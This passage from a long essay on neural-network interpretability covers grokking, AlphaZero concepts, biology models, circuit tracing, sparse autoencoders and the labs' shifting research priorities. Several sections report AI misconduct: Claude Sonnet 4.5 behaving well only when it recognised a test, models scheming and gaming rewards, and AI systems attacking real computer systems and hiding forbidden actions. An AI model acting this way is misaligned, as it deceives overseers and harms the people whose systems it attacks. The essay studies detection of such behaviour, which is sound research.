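Gradient routing doesn't make a network transparent. A developer would know where the knowledge is supposed to be, but the reserved neurons could be as hard to interpret as any others. Someone also has to label the training texts, as Guide Labs did for its concepts, and a dangerous passage with the wrong label would train the whole network, not just the reserved neurons. Dangerous knowledge can also be hard to separate from useful knowledge. Much of the knowledge about dangerous viruses is ordinary biology that a model also needs to answer medical questions, so a developer has to choose between deleting too much and leaving some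 dangerous knowledge in the model.

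## Can people learn from the ideas a network discovered?

Gradient routing works only for knowledge that developers can name in advance, such as facts about viruses. An unconstrained network may also learn ideas that no human has had or named, which is a more hopeful reason to study networks that people didn't design to be readable. A concept bottleneck model limited to human concepts can't use such ideas.

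Microscope AI would put such ideas to use by having people learn from a network without letting it act. Olah expected agents to outcompete microscopes, but he hadn't quite given up hope that machine learning researchers might turn to microscopes anyway, according to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Researchers have since tried to learn from networks trained on arithmetic, chess and biology.

### Adding by rotation

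Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113. Counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 50 + 80 gives 17. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 51 comes after 50.

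A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network instead places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. The number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

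cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

One of the frequencies it uses is 14, which makes each step from one number to the next a turn of 44.6°. Here is how it adds 50 and 80:

1. Leaving out full turns, 50 sits at 70.1°, with cosine 0.34 and sine 0.94. The number 80 sits at 328.1°, with cosine 0.85 and sine −0.53.
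2. The cosine of the sum is 0.34 × 0.85 − 0.94 × (−0.53) = 0.79. The sine is 0.94 × 0.85 + 0.34 × (−0.53) = 0.62.
3. The network scores every possible answer *c* by multiplying these two numbers by *c*'s own cosine and sine and adding the results. The number 17 sits at 38.2°, with cosine 0.79 and sine 0.62, so its score is 1 (apart from rounding), the highest possible.

One circle isn't enough, because 9 and 25 are only about 3° away from 17 on it and score 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, 17 would score 5, while 9 and 25 would score 1.4.

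Nanda and colleagues supported this explanation with several kinds of evidence. Activations throughout the network rise and fall in regular waves as the input numbers increase. The weights that turn neuron activations into scores are made up almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula that uses a single frequency, and replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't affect accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output badly hurt performance, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70%. Few explanations of a network come this close to meeting Gabriel Goh's standard that the readable version should be able to replace the original.

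The trigonometry is centuries old, so nobody learned new mathematics from the network, but people did learn how a network can come to find such a method. This one soon memorized its training pairs, but it couldn't add new pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Its accuracy on new pairs then rose sharply, a pattern called grokking. The rotation circuit had already been forming gradually since about the 1,400th pass, and the jump in accuracy came when the network lost its memorized answers.

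*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the idea from modular addition to other operations, such as combining permutations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts other researchers' proof that a solution of this kind maximizes the margin, which is roughly the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one. Language models also seem to arrange numbers along a helix and add them by rotation.

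### Chess without human teachers

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became better than any human. It never saw a human game, so any concepts it shares with human players must come from chess itself.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used linear probes to look for such concepts. They trained each probe on positions from human games to predict one concept from the activations of one layer. The concepts ranged from whether a player still has both bishops to the overall score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, gives a position.

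Probes began to detect many concepts in AlphaZero about 32,000 steps into a million-step training run. From the tenth layer on, they could eventually explain more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's score. Early in training, AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning depended mostly on how many pieces each side had. King safety and mobility became important later. A second training run went much the same way.

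Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, didn't show up in the probe results. Large errors could also be informative. In the 12 positions where a probe's estimate of Stockfish's score erred most in White's favour, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish searches such exchanges through to the end, so its score for a position doesn't need to account for the capture in advance, but AlphaZero's network apparently does account for it.

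McGrath and colleagues warn that probes reveal only correlations, so the network may not use a concept that a probe can read. Because people had to define every concept in advance, these probes also couldn't discover new ones. But the results suggest that a strong network can learn many human concepts without learning from people, which makes it more plausible that people could understand the rest of what it learned.

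### Four grandmasters go back to school

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went looking for the rest. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The researchers assumed that when it prefers one line of play to another, some concept explains why, and that the concept corresponds to a direction in the activations. They searched for it in four steps:

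1. They picked positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve something difficult.
2. For each position, they looked for a direction *v* along which the activations were at least as high in the chosen line as in the rejected ones: *v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ at every step, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the two sets of activations. Among the directions that met this condition, they took the one with the smallest total of absolute entries, which favours directions with few nonzero entries.
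3. They tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't know the concept could learn it from examples. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from the activations of AlphaZero's own games than from those of human games. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

They then taught some of the remaining concepts to four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. There were 12 or 16 puzzles in each round, so the published percentages correspond to these scores:

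| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In total, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons and 24 of 52 after. In one puzzle, a player moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal to draw a pawn forward to attack it, then moved it back to the natural square. The pawn's advance weakened the defence around the enemy king, which made a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later. Drawing a pawn forward is an old trick, but Schut and colleagues think the long-term queen sacrifice it prepared may be new. The player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

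Teaching didn't work for another concept, which involved playing for space while behind in material. One player found AlphaZero's move in the first round but missed it in the last.

All four players improved, but the study was small, and the last set of puzzles may have been easier. There was also no comparison group that studied randomly chosen AlphaZero positions. The researchers did make that comparison when they taught other networks, and random positions worked less well.

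Researchers used the network's internals only to choose the lessons. The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations, which are outputs. Chess players had already picked up some of its habits, such as advancing pawns at the edge of the board, just by going through its games, so it isn't clear how much the concept directions added.

### A clue in the blood

Perhaps the best example from biology so far is a 2026 project by Goodfire and Prima Mente. Prima Mente had trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, on human DNA, including the short fragments that circulate in the blood. With a classifier added, the model could detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample, but nobody knew how.

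Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and traced which features the diagnosis depended on. The diagnosis depended mostly on nine features, all of which tracked the length of the DNA fragments. Earlier research had led the team to expect methylation, a pattern of chemical tags on DNA, to matter most.

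The team then checked the idea without the big model. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in 81 people. They fitted a simple formula to those 11 measures and tested it on 25 people from another study.

They scored it by AUROC, the probability that the formula ranks a random patient above a random healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5.

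| Measurements used | AUROC in the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

On data from people with Parkinson's disease, the formula did no better than guessing, so it may be picking up something specific to Alzheimer's.

Interpretability helped here by revealing that fragment length matters, which a diagnosis alone doesn't show. Goodfire describes this contribution as "hypothesis triage", which seems about right, because reading the model made the idea a priority to test. Researchers were already using fragment length to detect cancer, so someone could have tried it on Alzheimer's without a neural network.

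The intervals are wide and overlap, and the same team proposed and tested the idea. Length might also reflect how a laboratory handled the samples rather than the disease. Larger tests are under way, and the trade publication GEN reports that Prima Mente is following patients over time.

An outside team has tested a finding about another model, Evo 2, which the Arc Institute trained on DNA from across the tree of life. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes a wide range of features that match known biological concepts, including one that marks prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested this feature on new genomes, with clean results on some and noisy results on others. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the feature averaged 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a less readable method, a neural network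 classifier based on Evo 2. The feature's score is impressive given that nobody trained it to find prophages, but biologists already knew about prophages.

### A scratch on the lens

Olah once compared a neural network to a telescope. People look through a telescope to learn about the stars, but a scratch on the lens can also appear in the picture. Similarly, a surprising feature in a biology model may reflect biology or only the model. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes this as a fundamental limitation. Training rewards accurate prediction, and a model can predict well without capturing the mechanism that produced its data.

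If two genes are usually active together, a model can predict one's activity from the other's without learning whether one controls the other or a third gene controls both. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, found roughly this in Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells. The models' features captured which proteins interact and which genes work together, but very little about which genes control which. Kendiukhov tested for signs of this control by 48 proteins that switch genes on and off, and found them for only five, even in a version of the test that used several tissues and did slightly better.

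In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov compared the models' circuits with experiments in which biologists turned down individual genes. The circuits predicted the correct direction of change 56.4% of the time, not much better than chance.

Researchers can still learn about biology from the models. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) reports that scGPT contains a map of how blood cells develop. The researchers turned the map into a separate algorithm, which they believe is the first competitive one extracted from such a model by mechanistic interpretability. A model may well represent which cells resemble one another without representing what causes them to change.

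Researchers should treat whatever they find in a model as a hypothesis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends deriving predictions from it and testing them with new data or experiments, preferably without using the model. The Alzheimer's team did part of this by testing a simple formula on new people.

Scientists can also use AI without looking inside it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had found a new enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, writes that about 950 agents searched a huge DNA database, mostly on their own. Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does, but the agents found it without anyone interpreting a network. Olah expected AI used this way to outcompete microscopes.

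### Could a transparent model have had the same ideas?

The Alzheimer's project is a good argument against limiting a model to concepts people have chosen. Experts listing the concepts in advance would have included methylation but might well have left out fragment length.

The argument is much weaker against weight-sparse models and Steerling, which learn some or all of their features in training. Constraints can also help a network discover ideas. Nanda and colleagues trained their network with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, and found that without this or a similar constraint, networks never learned to add pairs of numbers they hadn't seen. Weight decay is, however, a far milder constraint than forcing most weights to zero, as weight-sparse models do.

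Weight-sparse models might still miss ideas because they are less capable for the same compute, and the ideas most worth learning are probably in networks that outperform people. This is less of a problem for a model built for studying ideas than for a commercial chatbot, because the model doesn't have to be cheap enough to serve millions of customers, and some of the interesting networks are small. The main part of AlphaZero's network has only about 23 million weights. OpenAI's sparse models stayed readable at about that scale, so a sparse chess network might be feasible. Training one would be a good way to test whether sparse training preserves the ideas that made AlphaZero strong.

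In the Alzheimer's project, researchers studied an opaque network and then built a transparent model of the kind Rudin recommends, a formula with 11 inputs that a person can check.

### Ideas that people can't follow

Olah predicted that networks well beyond human level would have clear but alien concepts. Schut and colleagues think explaining such concepts may require a new language. They avoided needing one by giving the grandmasters puzzles and relying on them to spot what the examples had in common. Their study shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but it doesn't show what share, because they kept only concepts that another network could learn.

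Some of a machine's advantage can't be taught. AlphaZero can choose a complicated position because it can calculate what follows, while a human with limited time and energy is often wise to choose something simpler. Even a player who understands an idea may not trust it. In the final round, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else.

Puzzles would be less helpful in biology, because a biologist can't see what is going on in a long protein sequence the way a grandmaster can in a chess position. Researchers therefore ask language models to label the features of biology models. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a paper on a model that predicts protein structures, points out that the usual way of scoring these labels doesn't separate how interpretable a feature is from how well the language model writes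 explanations. Language models also learned their vocabulary from people, so they may give a new idea the name of the most similar old one.

The same researchers use each proposed label to make a prediction that could prove false. Tests like this might let biologists establish that a feature tracks something real in proteins long before anyone could explain what it is.

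## Has taking trained models apart delivered what was hoped?

Studying trained networks is useful only if people can understand them well enough for the task. Ruling out deliberate harm, as Olah hopes to do, requires a nearly complete account of the network. Checking whether a model has recognized a safety test requires much less understanding, and may involve finding only one direction in its activations.

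By late 2026, researchers could do several of the less demanding jobs. They were still far from a complete account of how a trained network works, and two of the leading teams had stopped treating that as their main goal.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) is one of the most detailed studies of the inside of a commercial language model. It traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time, arrived at particular answers.

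Haiku's neurons seemed too polysemantic to follow directly, so the team built a partial replacement for the model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method, which works roughly like this:

1. A second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, learns to imitate the model's MLP layers using features that are mostly inactive. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds its own input, but a transcoder computes what the MLP layers would have produced, so it can take their place. The one for Haiku had 30 million features.
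2. For each prompt, the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model. They also add error terms, which make up the difference between the replacement's activations and the real ones.
3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph, from which they remove everything that contributes little.
4. They sort the remaining features into groups with related meanings and label each group.

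The team gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and Haiku answered "Austin". The graph suggested that Haiku partly worked out the state first and partly relied on a memorized answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated others that push the model to name a capital. Together these led to "Austin", alongside a shortcut that skipped Texas.

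Because the graph describes the replacement model, the team then intervened in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". That result would be hard to explain unless the model had an intermediate step for the state.

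Haiku also seemed to plan its rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the next line began. Changing those features changed the last word of the next line, but only when the change was made at the line break. The team found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their attribution graphs contain error terms that nobody can interpret, and they take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why a head attended where it did. Some of the checks on the graphs are weaker than they appear, because the technique holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some effects before that layer match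 the graph. The researchers therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as its answer changing from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

A one-in-four success rate is impressive when a scientist can choose which prompts to study, but it is much less useful to an auditor, who needs to understand the specific prompt on which the model did something alarming.

### Reading the weights instead

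An attribution graph covers only one prompt, whereas the founders of the field wanted source code that holds for every input. The weights are the natural place to look, since they don't change from prompt to prompt. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why superposition could make the weights misleading even if researchers had found every feature.

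The colour network shows the problem. Suppose that a neuron in the next layer detects green, with weights of −0.5 and 0.87 on the two colour neurons. Its effective connection to each colour is the sum of these weights multiplied by that colour's pair of activations, which is 1 for green, −0.5 for red and −0.5 for blue. Someone who read these numbers would conclude that red and blue suppress the green detector. But the negative connections exist only because three colours have to share two neurons, and if the colours never appear together, red and blue never reduce the detector's response to green.

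Turner and colleagues call connections like these interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic had seen many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together across millions of tokens, but had no further evidence that these were interference. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a one-layer transformer, small enough that they could score each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps.

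If researchers could reliably identify interference, they could delete it and keep a sparse network containing only the circuits the model had learned. That network would resemble what OpenAI got by forcing weights to zero during training, but it would come from an ordinary model. However, results from one layer may not hold for a frontier model.

### How much does an autoencoder leave out?

Sparse autoencoders were the field's main hope for untangling features, but their approximations of a model's activations turned out to be rougher than many people realized. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq wrote in 2024 that when researchers replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's approximation, the model usually predicts text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying circuits means inserting autoencoders at several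 layers, which may worsen the model's predictions further.

Most papers hid this by reporting the change in loss on a linear scale. Bushnaq pointed out that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last.

A hundredfold loss is at the low end of the penalty that Gao and colleagues estimated for weight-sparse models, so the readable version of an ordinary model can perform about as badly as a model designed to be readable. People can still deploy the original model with its full abilities, but the explanation leaves out whatever accounts for the lost performance. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the hundredfold estimate seemed right, though converting loss into compute is difficult, and guessed that autoencoders could still be useful.

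Nanda's team spent much of 2024 testing whether taking trained models apart could deliver what was hoped. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes the effort with some regret. The team judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of features. It found designs that scored better but couldn't say what a lower error meant or how low the error had to be.

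Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly wrong. Attempts to use autoencoders to make models forget things also went poorly. AxBench tests how well methods detect concepts in a model and use them to steer it. Autoencoders do worse on it than even simple methods, according to *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes by Chris Potts of Stanford University on a rap about interpretability.

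Autoencoders did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. They helped reveal that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and they helped investigators find a goal that somebody had hidden in a model. Google DeepMind concluded that researchers who already have a question should build a dataset to answer it, and it cut back its work on autoencoders. Others have kept using them, and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) still called them a valuable tool in the June *Circuits Updates*.

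### The score that was too good

Google DeepMind's favourite example of useful interpretability comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and measured a misalignment rate of 0%. The rate was this low because the model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with this by using a steering vector, a direction that can be added to or subtracted from a model's activations. Researchers can find one by running the model on two prompts that differ mainly in the property of interest, then subtracting one set of activations from the other. In the colour network, red and green together give (0.5, 0.87), and green alone gives (−0.5, 0.87). The difference, (1, 0), is the direction for red. Subtracting it from red and blue together, (0.5, −0.87), leaves (−0.5,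 −0.87), which is blue alone.

When researchers subtracted a vector representing awareness of being tested, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders produced nothing better, despite years of work on them. The researchers still had a very incomplete picture of how the model worked.

The model's rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use may differ from 8%. The vector only partly removed the awareness, and Google DeepMind warns that it is hard to tell whether a change in behaviour comes from removing the awareness or from otherwise disturbing the model. But the experiment showed that the 0% was misleading, which Anthropic needed to know before release.

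### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

This case helps explain why Nanda's team gave up on complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In the approach it calls pragmatic interpretability, researchers choose a problem that matters for making AGI go well, then find a task on today's models that measures progress on that problem. They try simple methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought or training a probe, and develop new methods only if those fail.

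The task can still test understanding. For example, a researcher who thinks that a model's refusals depend on a single direction can remove that direction and see whether the model starts to comply with harmful requests. The result is informative even if no one understands the rest of the network.

The team gives both encouraging and discouraging reasons for the change. Models now do things such as scheming and gaming their rewards, which gives researchers better problems to study. But ambitious work had progressed less than the team had hoped, and most existing techniques struggled with large models that act as agents and write long chains of thought. The team also took seriously the possibility that AGI would arrive within two to five years, so it wanted research that would be useful by then.

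Several technical obstacles make a complete account hard to reach:

- Models can spread a feature over several layers, so decomposing one layer at a time may miss it.
- Autoencoders and similar methods have a large approximation error that shows no sign of going away.
- When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts may compensate. This self-repair makes the part look less important than it is.
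- An agent's behaviour depends on many generated tokens and on the results of its tool calls, so explaining how it chose one token explains little of what it did.

Google DeepMind regards ambitious work as one bet among several and doesn't think it should stop. It saw some progress on transparent models but "no signs that the techniques will become cheap enough" for frontier models. That was a fair judgement of weight-sparse transformers, but it came before Steerling-8B, whose concept layer seems to need much less compute.

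Steerling leaves most of its network opaque, but Nanda's team accepts partial understanding of trained networks, and designers can reasonably ask to be held to the same standard. If knowing one direction in Sonnet 4.5 was useful, a model with one dependable readable layer might be useful too, and its designers should get to compete on the same practical tasks.

### Words from the middle of a model

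Anthropic's interpretability team moved in a similar direction in 2026. It reported that its language models have an internal workspace that influences their reasoning. It also introduced the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which reads out concepts a model represents partway through its layers. On the Dallas question, a lens that worked well would show "Texas" in the middle layers, even though the model never writes that word.

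A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation would change if each input rose slightly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in the October *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens averages such tables over many token positions to get one fixed table for each layer. Multiplying a layer's activations by its table turns them into a list of words that a person can read.

The average gives every position equal weight, so very noisy positions can distort it. Suppose nine positions show a slope of 2, meaning a certain activation promotes the word "Texas", and a tenth shows −38. The average is −2, so the lens would show the activation suppressing "Texas". An improved version, the J++ lens, sorts the activations into clusters and fits a separate table to each. It then combines the tables using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. In the researchers' tests, it found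 the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

A lens like this shows which concepts are present, but not how the model computed them or what it will do with them. It also depends on the model's vocabulary, so a concept without its own word, like the alien ones Olah expected in very capable networks, might show up as a few loosely related words or not at all.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

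On December 3, 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from its original agenda, which was mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had shifted substantially towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

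Lindsey's reasons mostly concern what safety work now needs. Developers want to catch misbehaviour during training and after release. Reading a model's written reasoning may become less reliable, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its steps than earlier Claude models could. Claude and other systems had also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating such incidents often need to know what the model was representing when it acted.

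Full decomposition may still be possible, but a team that thought it was nearly finished would probably have hurried to finish it, because a complete account would answer all of these questions. The new horizon runs from about June 2027 to June 2028, so the work would start to be useful around the time by which Amodei wanted to be able to detect most problems in a model. If Anthropic achieves that, it will probably do so with probes, lenses and steering, without anything like readable source code.

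Early on, people could hope that a trained network would eventually become as readable as one designed to be transparent. The two teams now offer only useful measurements of networks that remain mostly unexplained.

### Was the tangle a misreading?

Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on the early circuits research at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, thinks the field gave up on reading networks directly for a bad reason. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the messy neurons that had worried him and other researchers.

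Cammarata re-examined two of the field's best-known examples, both from InceptionV1. The first was a neuron that responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it was detecting a V shape shared by both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on his essay. The second was a car feature that seemed to spread over several dog neurons in the next layer. He and Olah had thought this stored the car feature so that later neurons could recover it, but he now finds that no later neuron reads that combination. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.

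The last layer of InceptionV1 seemed even worse, with almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools for examining neurons. Retraining the network with later architectural changes, which developers had introduced to help deep layers learn, fixed most of the problem. The retrained network had the same size and training data, but he could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer.

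He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300 and found them legible at every size. Smaller networks had broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had a neuron for each kind. This differs from what superposition predicts. On his account, a small network that had to handle red, orange and blue would use one neuron for red and orange and another for blue, whereas the colour network described at the start gives three unrelated colours overlapping codes.

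Neurons in language models often respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of this to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to new things during training, each related to an earlier one. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would probably call it polysemantic.

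In 2023 the outlook for language models had been bleak. Bricken and colleagues scored neurons in a small model for readability on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. His new preliminary audit covers Qwen3-32B, a much more recent open-weight model. It counts a neuron's positive and negative extremes separately, because each can have its own meaning:

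| What the audit found | Share of extremes |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

These numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations a researcher includes. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which Cammarata counts as related. But a clever person can find some relation between almost any two things after the fact. Watching neurons develop during training, as he did with "diy", gives some protection against this, because the links have to appear in the order the explanation requires.

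### Ninety-two per cent of the activity

Goodfire followed the essay with a more systematic study in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) first tested how much of the neurons' activity matters in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each time the model processed text, they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9%.

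A 2.9% rise in reducible loss is like training with about 1.8 times less compute, by the illustrative formula used earlier with α at 0.05. The true factor is larger because the 2.9% is a rise in total loss, which includes a part that no model can remove. If half the loss were reducible, the factor would be about 3. That is still much smaller than the factor of 10 to 100 that Bushnaq estimated for autoencoders. However, the two experiments aren't equivalent, because Tigges and colleagues left the strong activations unchanged instead of replacing them with an explanation.

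They next traced what makes each neuron fire and what its firing affects. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which a second AI model used in several tests:

1. Given a passage, it predicted whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
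2. It predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The researchers removed the neuron's activity and put the predicted values back in its place. Where the neuron fired strongly, this undid 73% of the damage that such a repair could possibly undo.
3. It wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the least impressive result, because random text is easy to tell apart from text about, say, Colorado. Writing a passage that beats 10 billion tokens of existing text is much harder without a good idea of what the neuron detects. The 73% is encouraging, but it applies to replacing one neuron at a time. Gabriel Goh's old standard would require replacing all of them together, and the errors could then add up.

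Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. One that mostly responds to Colorado, for example, has a rare second role involving tornadoes. Rare roles can safely be ignored when summarising how readable a model is on average, but they could matter a great deal to an auditor looking for behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations.

### Objections to the good news

Some readers called Cammarata's essay the most important AI paper of the year, but other researchers were much less impressed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Potts thought the essay amounted to little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an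 unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall situation.

The November study partly answers Potts, since it tested descriptions of neurons on a modern model with numbers that others can check. It doesn't really answer Hilton, because accurate labels for neurons don't explain how the neurons work together. Cammarata himself says the result is not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

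Cammarata's findings also don't show that superposition is wrong. His case does get some help from *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, which describes several ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In the simplest, two neurons store two features as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere, because multiplying the pairs entry by entry and adding the results gives zero. So a neuron that responds to several features isn't proof of superposition.

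By the same reasoning, it can occur even when each neuron stands for something different, because the neurons' outputs still have to overlap in the much narrower residual stream. The interference weights that Turner and colleagues studied arise there, and they would complicate reading a program from the weights even if every neuron had a single, obvious meaning.

Another objection concerns the choice of test data, since a description that works on ordinary text may fail on the unusual inputs where a model misbehaves. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that the field's original purpose was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. testingthewaters also regrets that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's methods work on closed models, but expects that at least some do.

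### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Even an explanation that passes its tests may be an illusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and detected apparent brain activity. If a scanner measures 10,000 points and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, about ten will appear active even in a dead fish. Neuroscientists can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence when they make many comparisons.

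A network with random weights is the equivalent of a dead salmon. It has learned nothing, but common interpretability methods can still produce convincing explanations of it. For example, a random network scrambles its input but usually doesn't destroy the information in it, so a probe can often learn to detect, say, whether a sentence is a question, even though the network doesn't use that property for anything.

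*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that AI interpretability has a deeper problem than the salmon study did, because more than one explanation often fits the same record of a network's computation. In Drori's pronoun circuits, for example, two different rules worked equally well on the sentences used for pruning. The paper argues that researchers should treat an interpretation as a statistical claim about causes, which comes with rival explanations and uncertainty.

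By that standard, the Sacramento experiment holds up fairly well, because the researchers fixed their labels before they intervened, and an intervention based on a mistaken account would be unlikely to change the network's answer from one state's capital to another's. Goodfire's November study compared neurons with random directions in the same model, which is a step towards a proper baseline. Cammarata's judgements of image neurons are more open to doubt, because an expert who expects to see a concept may find one. It would help if other people rated neurons from the original and improved networks without knowing which was which, and also rated neurons from an untrained network.

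### Readability as a by-product

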